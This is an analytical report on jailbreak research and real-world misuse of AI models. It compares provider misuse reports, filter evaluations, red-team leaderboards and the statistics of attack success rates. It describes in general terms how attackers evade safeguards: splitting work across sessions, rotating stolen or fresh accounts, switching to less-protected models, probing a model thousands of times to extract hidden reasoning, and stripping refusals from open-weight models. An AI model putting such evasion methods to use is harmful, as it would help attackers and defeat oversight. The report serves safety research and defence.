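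Attackers also lied about who they were. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), they often told Gemini to act as a security expert and made up a reason for the work. One group linked to China did this while looking for weaknesses in routers.

Academic papers also often use invented roles, so researchers are at least studying a method that attackers use. A project split over many sessions is harder to study with a public list of forbidden requests, because it may not contain any. Evtimov complained that researchers neglect attacks that take several turns of a conversation. These attackers went further and spread their work across separate conversations, so a filter that reads one conversation at a time would miss the connection.

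### Several models and other people's accounts

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program use a paid account. Careless owners sometimes leave these keys exposed online. The hacktivist rotated among several keys so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic.

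As far as Anthropic could tell, the hacktivist worked alone. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had breached at least 14 of them. One breach yielded about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search engine for people connected with the targeted movement and published it on the dark web.

According to Anthropic, stolen keys attract attackers because they can be resold, somebody else pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took keys from companies they had broken into and used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other targets. The keys came from Anthropic's customers, not from its own systems. This complicates a trust and safety team's usual remedy of banning the account, because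 the account belongs to a victim.

Attackers without stolen keys can often replace a lost account. One man in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts while mass-producing fake news with Claude. The May edition of Google's report describes software that registers accounts automatically, and a group that pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. The unlimited tries allowed in jailbreak experiments are therefore fairly realistic for an organised group, although the group still loses some time and money with each ban, which the experiments leave out.

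The assumption that an attacker uses only one model is less realistic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models run locally.

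An experiment would have recorded ChatGPT's refusal as a failed attack. OpenAI's safeguard worked, but the campaign went ahead anyway. The campaign had little effect, for reasons other than the refusal, and the videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each.

Some attackers automate switching between models. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. Some of the scientists worked on making viruses more transmissible, research that can help with vaccines but can also make a pathogen more dangerous. The platform's developer built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

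The dating studio also used several models, but it did so because each handled a different task. Claude ran the conversations, a smaller model from another company suggested replies to the gig workers, and a third produced pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that attackers increasingly appeared to combine models.

Timm and colleagues expected attackers who failed against a well-protected model to look for a less protected one, and Anthropic reports a case of this. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, wanted to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 by collecting its answers as training data. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards led them to give up on it and turn to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it is not a neutral source.

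Attackers also rely heavily on tools other than AI. The people running a Cambodian romance scam used ChatGPT to write advertisements and translate messages, but they found their victims through targeted advertising on social media and moved them to Telegram. In a Russian propaganda operation, one prompt produced seven posts, and OpenAI later found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

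Much of what attackers ask language models to do is ordinary office work. Google's investigators found that attackers most commonly used the models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in an influence operation that had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove links and format data for spreadsheets. Attackers don't need a jailbreak for such requests, because no sensible policy would have the model refuse them.

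### Scams, child abuse images and elections

Providers' records are most informative about activity on their own models. The 43 experts in the Google-led study by Kelley and colleagues mostly deal with the results of misuse, whichever model was used. These experts came from companies, civil society and universities, with eight to ten in each of five fields, including child safety and violent extremism.

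Each field had one six-hour workshop between March 2024 and January 2025. Participants described memorable experiences with generative AI, had a short lesson on it and predicted how their field would change. They then discussed how attackers might use the technology, and most workshops ended with everyone writing an optimistic story about defenders two years in the future.

Experts in all five fields thought AI had made attacks faster and larger. A romance scammer who used to write to a handful of people could now use a dashboard to supervise chatbots writing to many more. One child safety expert said the workload sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year, while resources stagnated.

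Participants also thought AI had enabled new people to carry out attacks. Fraud required less skill and money than before, and teenagers could use apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Participants had found that mainstream models were often easy to jailbreak with little technical knowledge, which matches the experience of Microsoft's red team.

In child safety, AI threatens detection by hash matching. That method worked because offenders mostly circulated the same images for years, perhaps several hundred thousand of them, but a model can produce any number of new ones.

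Scam experts were calmer, because fraud was already an industry with specialists in fake accounts and bulk email, and companies were already using AI against it. These experts expected AI to help both fraudsters and companies, and the uneasy balance between them to continue. Election experts thought AI might change fairly little, because falsehoods were already plentiful and hard to moderate, and the attackers, some of them governments, already had far greater resources.

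The attacker in a jailbreak paper is more realistic for some kinds of misuse than for others. An abusive image of a child is illegal almost everywhere and does harm as soon as it exists, so an experiment that stops at the model's output captures much of the problem. A scammer's message does no financial damage until somebody pays. Violent extremists have even more steps to complete, from propaganda and recruitment to raising money and planning an attack, and a model may help with any of them.

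These are experts' impressions and expectations, not counts of attacks. Each field had only one group, and the discussions could have gone differently with other participants. Four of the five authors worked at Google, which hosted the workshops, and the participants knew Google was involved. The last workshop took place before the period covered by Anthropic's 832-account study, so the experts were describing an earlier generation of models.

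### What misuse records leave out

The published cases contain hardly anything like GCG. Elaborate jailbreaks could still be important, because a method that is rare in a company's records may be more common in actual use. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model with simple tricks and the company catches half of them. Another 100 use elaborate attacks that are much harder to notice, and it catches two. Elaborate attacks would then make up about 0.4% of the recorded cases, even though about 9% of the people misusing the model used them.

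$$\text{share in the records} = \frac{2}{500 + 2} \approx 0.4\%$$

$$\text{true share} = \frac{100}{1{,}000 + 100} \approx 9\%$$

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates. But companies certainly miss some misuse. Anthropic found a campaign of fake political posts in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. Without those tips, Anthropic might not have noticed either one.

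Anthropic looks for notable and novel cases to publish, so a spectacular new jailbreak ought to be a strong candidate. The absence of any from the published cases is some evidence that investigators seldom find them. This evidence is weak, though, because a company has good reason not to publish, or even hint at, a method that might still work.

Companies know even less about the harm that follows. In the Cambodian romance scam, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Scammers may exaggerate their success in reports to their bosses, and the same reports go into ChatGPT.

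Attackers who use open-weight models leave no trace in a provider's records. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account ended the design work but did not stop the system. Anthropic would have had no record of the project if the consultant had also used a local model to design it.

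Several of the experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops had seen attackers move toward open-source models. One, who worked on hate and harassment, said that people who had experimented with commercial chatbots were switching as the chatbots' safeguards improved. A child safety expert had found that offenders mostly used widely shared open-source models. The attackers most capable of an elaborate jailbreak may also find this switch easiest, since they have the skills to adapt and run a model themselves.

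An attack can also be rare because a safeguard prevents it. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers block such work on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of the weakest, which Anthropic believes gave mostly clerical help. If the company removed the classifiers because so few people had got past them, it might soon see far more misuse of this kind.

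At least one documented attacker, though its motive was commercial, followed a procedure close to that of a typical jailbreaking paper. An AI developer, which Anthropic does not name, wanted Claude's detailed reasoning as training material for its own model. Anthropic hides that reasoning to prevent such copying. The developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer then used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign. It also had the money and expertise to use whatever academics published.

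A skilled attacker can also provide jailbroken models to unskilled ones. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers don't need to know how to jailbreak a model. In a count of attackers, they would look unsophisticated even if the service depended on a sophisticated method that only one person had worked out.

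These gaps are not evidence that elaborate jailbreaks are common or do much damage. Evidence for either claim may have to come partly from outside the providers' records. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no state-backed hackers or propagandists gain a breakthrough capability from AI. By May, it had found criminals preparing to use a previously unknown software flaw in a mass attack. Its investigators were highly confident that an AI model had helped write the attack code, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating. They did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini, so Google could not have learned of the attack by monitoring Gemini's users.

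## Testing a model alone and testing a deployed service

An attack that works on a model can still fail against the service built around it. Experiments on jailbreaks can have any of three targets:

- A bare model has only its refusal training. Nothing else checks the prompt or the answer.
- A filtered model also has programs that check prompts, answers or both.
- A product adds accounts. The company can compare what a customer asks today with what the same customer asked last week, pass suspicious cases to an investigator and ban people.

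The hotel owner who wants four hundred fake reviews could easily succeed against a filtered model and still lose his account.

Anyone can test an open-weight model on its own. Outsiders normally test a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, through the developer's API, the connection that lets other programs use the model. The developer may run filters behind the API, so an outsider who gets a refusal cannot always tell whether it came from the model or a filter. Only the developer, or a tester with special access, can turn the filters off and try the same prompt again.

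Outsiders can also open an account and attack a product, but they learn little about bans and monitoring this way. A filter reacts within seconds, but an investigator may take days, and by then the researcher has scored the answer and moved on. If the researcher isn't banned, the company may have missed the activity, or it may have noticed and decided that it was research. A researcher who is banned after sending thousands of questions about weapons still learns little about whether the company would notice someone who sends three a week. Researchers also cannot see a company's thresholds or the customers it has banned by mistake.

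### Adding filters to the experiment

Papers that attack bare models may exaggerate how well the same attacks would work against a deployed service. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by combining ten published attacks with seven models and six filters. Five of the models were small and open-weight, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. All seven are now old. The filters included LlamaGuard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, and o3, a general OpenAI model that the researchers used as a detector without special training.

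The team merged five public collections of prompts and removed those that were nearly the same, which left 417 harmful requests. It paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. By the team's definition, a jailbreak succeeds against the whole system only if the input filter accepts the prompt, the output filter accepts the answer, and the judge finds the answer harmful. The main tables report something simpler:

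$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that neither filter flags}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Here is how five combinations of attack and model fared:

| Attack and model | Success rate with no added filter | Pass rate, OpenAI's moderation filter | Pass rate, LlamaGuard | Pass rate, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN on Mistral-7B | 98% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| TAP on Mistral-7B | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
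| PAIR on GPT-4o | 54% | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| CodeChameleon on GPT-4o | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| Crescendo on GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

The pass rate counts every attempt that gets past the filter, whether or not the answer was harmful, so it is only an upper limit on the attack's success. An attack called DeepInception never succeeded against one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the judge, yet 27% of its attempts got past OpenAI's moderation filter because the answers contained nothing harmful.

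Filtering a model's answers as well as its prompts often helped. CodeChameleon disguises a request as a programming task, and LlamaGuard flagged only 39% of the resulting prompts to GPT-4o. The answers were harder to disguise, and LlamaGuard flagged 85% of them. GradSafe, a filter that examines only prompts, flagged none of these attempts.

Crescendo works gradually through a conversation, the kind of attack Evtimov accused researchers of neglecting. LlamaGuard and o3 still caught nearly all the Crescendo attacks, because each conversation as a whole looked harmful by the end. The Iranian malware developer in Anthropic's records would have been harder to catch, because the developer spread the work over separate sessions.

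Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, and that earlier papers may have overestimated the practical threat. The detection result is less impressive than it sounds because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request in the test, and a filter that flags everything will detect any attack. The results for o3 are better evidence, since it let through less than 5% of attempts in most cases while flagging 14% of the harmless requests.

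A few figures in the 2025 preprint also cannot be right. According to one table, PromptGuard flagged 99% of PAIR's prompts to GPT-4o, yet 29% of the attempts passed both checks. These errors don't change the overall pattern, which holds across dozens of combinations.

A more serious limitation is that most of the ten attacks were designed to defeat refusal training, and the researchers did not adapt them to defeat the filters. Nasr and colleagues showed how badly defences can perform once attackers adapt to them. The low pass rates are good evidence that an attack copied from a paper will often fail against a filtered model, but much weaker evidence that someone who knows about the filter and has a week to get round it would fail.

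### False alarms among millions of conversations

The harmless requests in the test were deliberately similar to harmful ones. At least one filter flagged a request for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party, whose harmful counterpart asked for a poem praising the Nazis. Without jailbreaks, LlamaGuard flagged 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 77% and 5%. In the version published in July 2026, Xin and colleagues still call for filters that flag fewer harmless requests.

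An error rate of a few per cent may look tolerable, but half of the requests in this test were harmful. On a real service, nearly all of them are innocent. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

$$\text{harmful conversations flagged} = 0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 950$$

$$\text{innocent conversations flagged} = 0.005 \times 9{,}999{,}000 \approx 50{,}000$$

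$$\text{share of flags that are right} \approx \frac{950}{950 + 50{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

If the company reduces the error rate tenfold, to 0.05% of innocent conversations, the filter still flags about 5,000 of them, and only about 16% of its flags are right.

In the experiment, 94% of LlamaGuard's flags were correct. With the same two error rates, only about 0.16% would be correct on the imaginary service. That figure is too low, because most people's questions resemble harmful requests much less than the test's harmless requests do. But a company can learn almost nothing about a filter's precision in use from its precision in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

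The company cannot sensibly ban the people behind all 51,000 flagged conversations to get rid of those behind 950. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each conversation, reading them all takes about 2,500 hours. A more careful program could check them first. In Xin and colleagues' test, o3 took seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation. Running it on all 10 million conversations would cost $96,000, but running it on only the flagged ones would cost about $490.

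Account records help too. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 customers with 20 conversations each, and the company investigates a customer only after three flags. If the filter with the 0.5% error rate made its mistakes at random, about 67 innocent customers would reach three flags, while somebody who misused the model every time almost certainly would. But the mistakes are not random. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may set off the filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason, so the company still needs people who can distinguish these customers from those misusing the model.

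A jailbreak experiment that contains only harmful requests cannot measure any of this. Some newer tests at least include harmless ones. *Toward a safer future*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published on 1 December 2026, introduces an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index still gives more weight to refusals because it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns.

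### Minutes and hours of expert work

Skilled attackers can usually get past filters, but it takes them longer. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers to test safeguards in partnership with the companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak that got one system to answer requests about biological misuse. The other system took an expert more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required developing a new jailbreak.

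AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI's success is compatible with the high detection rates in Xin and colleagues' experiment, because AISI's experts could study how a system responded and change their approach, while Xin and colleagues used attacks from existing papers.

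The 40-fold difference comes from a single pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended fields, so it doesn't measure how fast safeguards are improving in general. AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems and requests measured. Even among very recent releases, some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours.

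AISI also took much longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other requests to the same model, partly because some monitoring programs cover only one kind of misuse. Coverage could be patchy even within one field, and models sometimes answered harmful requests without any jailbreak.

AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to block when few legitimate requests resemble it. False positives help explain why. Few customers have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus more deadly, so a company can filter such requests strictly without blocking many legitimate ones. But a fraudulent advertisement may differ from an honest one only in being untrue, so a filter strict enough to stop it would also block many honest advertisers.

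More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance in a public attack competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. In AISI's view, the effort a company had put into its defences mattered most. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can read a language or an encoding that the weaker program monitoring it cannot.

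Seven hours of expert work is a considerable obstacle to a beginner, whom AISI would expect to take far longer. But if the jailbreak becomes public and the company doesn't fix the weakness, the next person may need only minutes, as AISI's expert did with the known jailbreak. The seven hours probably include little or no time lost to bans, since the companies had agreed to the tests.

### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

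FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, measures the same kind of resistance in dollars. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is based on Timm and colleagues' search for universal jailbreaks. Their 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

The team tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half stated a harmful aim openly, and the other half asked for technical details that have hardly any legitimate use, without mentioning a purpose. Two outside experts reviewed each technical request and disagreed most over chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge often has industrial or educational uses.

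Running all 1,500 combinations on all the requests for four models would have meant more than two million attempts, so the team eliminated the weak ones in stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a field, then on half of another 24, and finally on 75% of all 72. Only those that passed the last stage counted as universal jailbreaks:

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
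|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because on 600 human-labeled answers the team's automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit on what this kind of search would cost if a universal jailbreak exists.

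*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It says the dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price. A criminal who had to build the software first would pay much more than $58, and one who copied a working jailbreak from a forum might pay nothing.

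Like AISI's results, FAR.AI's vary by field, and a single score for each model would have hidden the differences. For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons among the expert combinations, and Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

The team ran all the tests through the companies' APIs. Each attack was a single message, sometimes with prepared follow-ups, and the team scored the answer. The leaderboard therefore measures a model together with whatever filters its developer runs, and a result of zero doesn't show whether the model or the filters stopped the attacks. Timm and colleagues believe the strongest results reflect more than a year of work on several layers of defence. They advise developers to improve training, use independent filters,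 and monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals.

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. The paper reports no objections from them. A developer could reasonably object that the leaderboard ignores account bans. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, and a company might well ban a customer who sent even a small fraction of them. Scores based on answers cannot show whether it would. The objection would carry more weight if the company published how quickly it bans such customers and how often they come back.

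### Bans and repeated attempts

A ban limits how many times an attacker can try, which matters more when each attempt is less likely to succeed. The security company Gray Swan pays members of the public to attack AI models, so they have no reason to fear a ban for it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a contest with 24 models, held from 16 to 27 November 2026. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In a separate test of requests for help with biological weapons, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

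A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent, then after $n$ attempts

$$\text{chance of at least one success} = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, someone who loses their account after 20 attempts has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. With 200 attempts, the chance is 45%. At 20 attempts per account, the man in Bangladesh who went through 29 accounts would have had 580 attempts and a chance of about 82%. Real attempts are not independent, because some people learn from their failures and others keep repeating an idea that won't work. Even so, the calculation suggests that a ban achieves much more if the company can also stop the same person from opening another account.

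Independent evidence about whole products is scarce. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, provided some in November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Each produced a feasible plan for an attack in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two involved the electrical grid. GAO used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

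GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform. The companies' responses included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts, but the testers got around them with common techniques. None of the information was new, but the platforms assembled it within hours, and GAO would have expected that to take weeks or months.

Four cases are too few to give a success rate, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. But they show that a product's safeguards can detect an attack and still fail to prevent it. Even then, detection is of some value to a trust and safety team. A real plotter who obtained the plan but lost an account along the way might have given investigators a name, a payment card or a reason to call the police. An experiment that ends once the model answers would record the same result whether or not anyone had been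 alerted.

### When the bare model is the realistic target

For open-weight models, testing the model alone is realistic. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' APIs but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. A paper that attacks Mistral-7B on a laboratory computer is therefore a suitable test of the risk from people who download the model, but it overstates the risk from a commercial service that runs the model behind LlamaGuard, where AutoDAN's success rate falls from 98% to at most 13%.

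People who have downloaded a model may not need a jailbreak, because they can change the model itself. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model and that users can disable any monitoring programs supplied with it. The developer cannot fix a weakness in copies already on other people's computers. Good resistance to jailbreak prompts therefore offers little protection once a model has been downloaded.

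FAR.AI's own work shows how useful such models can be to someone who wants no refusals. The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write most of its harmful requests and to produce sample answers for its judges. It then had three other open-weight models rate the technical requests, because closed models often refused.

One possible safeguard that would remain in a downloaded model is leaving certain harmful material out of its training data. AISI describes early evidence that this can keep a model from learning dangerous skills without making it worse at harmless tasks. How precisely this works in practice is still unclear.

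The right target for testing also depends on whether an attacker can avoid the service by downloading a model. A pupil who wants the answers to tonight's exercises has to use the school's chatbot, even if it runs on an open-weight model, and the school can add filters and check accounts. Somebody who wants malware can download the model instead. Against that kind of attacker, safeguards on closed services matter mainly while those services are more capable than anything available for download. In 2025, AISI put that lead at four to eight months, so even excellent safeguards on the best closed models might delay some kinds of misuse by less than a year. AISI considers the delay worthwhile because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

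## What an attack success rate measures, and how it relates to harm

Most of the experiments described so far produce a percentage. These percentages can't always be compared directly, because two papers that both report 60% may have measured different things. The answers counted as successes also may not have been harmful.

### The parts of the formula

Written out in full, the attack success rate for a list of $n$ requests is

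$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L_{\phi}(\tau(P_i)),\,P_i\big)$$

The researcher chooses each part:

- $P_i$ is a request from the list, such as one of AdvBench's 520.
- $\tau$ is the transformation, meaning whatever the jailbreak does to the request. Papers often send the requests unaltered as well, to get a baseline.
- $L_\phi$ is the system under attack, run with the settings $\phi$. These include the developer's standing instructions, the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. At a high temperature, a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time.
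- $J$ is the judge, which compares the answer with the original request and gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because many papers count requests rather than attempts. A researcher who sends each of 100 requests 50 times may report the share of the 100 requests that succeeded at least once. This share can be far higher than the share of the 5,000 attempts that succeeded.

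### A rate as an estimate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, ask in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when it is meaningful to compare two attack success rates. They start with an example from medicine. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, the figures matter to doctors as estimates of how future patients will fare. But if the 65% is for two-year survival and the 40% is for three-year survival, the comparison is useless, however many patients took part.

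An attack success rate is also an estimate of a probability, and the threat model defines which one. In their version, a threat model has to state three things:

- what really counts as a success, which the judge only approximates
- which requests attackers might make, which the researcher's list is supposed to represent
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, resources and number of tries

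The rate then estimates the probability that attacking such a request under those conditions produces an answer that really counts as a success. Comparing two rates makes sense if the probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its probability accurately.

Even when the same test is run on both models, a lower rate for the new model may only mean that its developer trained it on the public list of requests.

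Comparing attack success rates between kinds of harm is also risky. A model may appear weaker on adult content than on hate speech because the test's adult-content requests were ones it could more easily be led to comply with. The comparison would be more meaningful if the requests came from real use of a service, because the rates would then measure how often the model complied with each kind of request in practice. Trust and safety teams have such data, but university researchers seldom do.

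The argument applies only to comparisons of attack success rates. A tester who gets a model to reveal a customer's address has found a problem worth fixing, however often the attack works.

### One try or fifty

Suppose a request succeeds 2% of the time on one try. If a researcher makes 50 independent tries and counts the request as a success when any of them works, the probability becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 64\%$$

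Neither the model nor the attack has changed.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this flaw. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's settings but not the request. They reported success rates against one of Meta's Llama 2 models of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based method. But Generation Exploitation selected from 392 answers to each request, while GCG had only one. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

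To separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra tries, the Microsoft team sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 different settings, 49 times each. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% for nearly all settings, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature.

To see how this can happen, suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, while at a high temperature every request succeeds 20% of the time. One try per request gives a success rate of about 20% in both cases. With fifty tries per request, the rate is still 20% at the low temperature but almost 100% at the high one. The real shift was less extreme but in the same direction. The higher temperature gave many requests that would otherwise have always failed a small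 chance of success, so they could succeed over repeated tries.

Many jailbreaks may therefore owe part of their success to repetition. The team took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. Of these requests, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, and many others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak that gets 50 tries should at least have a higher success rate than the plain request sent 50 times.

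The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. An attack that keeps rewording the request scored 64%, and DeepInception, which uses fictional scenarios, scored 32%. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, rewording scored 16% and DeepInception 66%. This change gave DeepInception more answers and reduced the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries alone may not explain the reversal.

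Counting the best of 50 responses is legitimate if an attacker could do the same. Someone who has downloaded a model can easily ask 50 times. They must still recognise the good answer, which is easy for a program they can run but much harder for a laboratory procedure that only an expert could check. On a commercial service, each attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the attack.

### Mistakes by the judge

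The judge can distort a rate even when everyone agrees on the number of tries. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. On average, the judge will report

$$\text{reported rate} = (\text{share of successes caught}) \times \alpha + (\text{share of failures wrongly counted}) \times (1 - \alpha)$$

If the true rate is 10%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 10% of failures, the result is

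$$0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.18$$

The paper will report an attack success rate of 18%, but half of the attacks it counts as successes will have failed. The share of counted successes that are mistakes grows as real successes become rarer, as it does with a filter's false alarms.

A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, yet it reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other. Its errors on the first model are mostly failures counted as successes, while its errors on the second are mostly missed successes. In practice, researchers in an earlier study noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

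A judge's errors do more damage when each request is tried many times. If a judge mistakes 10% of failures for successes, and its errors are independent, there is a 99.5% chance that it will count at least one of 50 harmless answers as a success. Nguyen and colleagues may have seen this effect when they sent 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once when judged by keyword matching, but the rate was 80% when judged by a trained classifier, 50% by a larger language model, and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. Some of the answers that passed the keyword test were incoherent.

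They also found why translation attacks scored so much higher with keyword matching than with a model as judge. In 31 of the 50 final answers they examined from Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, so keyword matching counts them as successes.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. The HarmBench project's classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The other three judges, all small general-purpose models, caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, though 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. Adding a sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of these small models' correct verdicts. Larger judges might do better,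 and Gao did not try to improve the judges' instructions.

If a judge flags too many answers as harmful, Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the share of its flags that are correct, which is 83.5% for the HarmBench classifier. But that share depends on how common harmful answers are. In Gao's data, about 45% of the answers were harmful, and the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If it made mistakes at the same rates on a well-defended model with only 5% harmful answers, the reported rate would be about 20%, and the correction would only lower it to about 17%.

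Rearranging the earlier formula works better:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{share of failures wrongly counted}}{\text{share of successes caught} - \text{share of failures wrongly counted}}$$

For the reported 18%, this gives $(0.18 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 10\%$, which is the true rate. Researchers would need to know the judge's error rates for that model and attack, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

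*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the judge's single verdict with several simpler tasks that a language model can do more reliably. The method prioritizes avoiding false successes, even if it misses some real ones.

### Successes that break no rule

An attack success rate doesn't measure harm if the requests are harmless, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The 160 requests that the Microsoft team reused were supposed to violate the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google, but some are for tips on using adult dating apps or explanations of how subscriptions to adult websites work. The models in the original comparison answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without any jailbreak.

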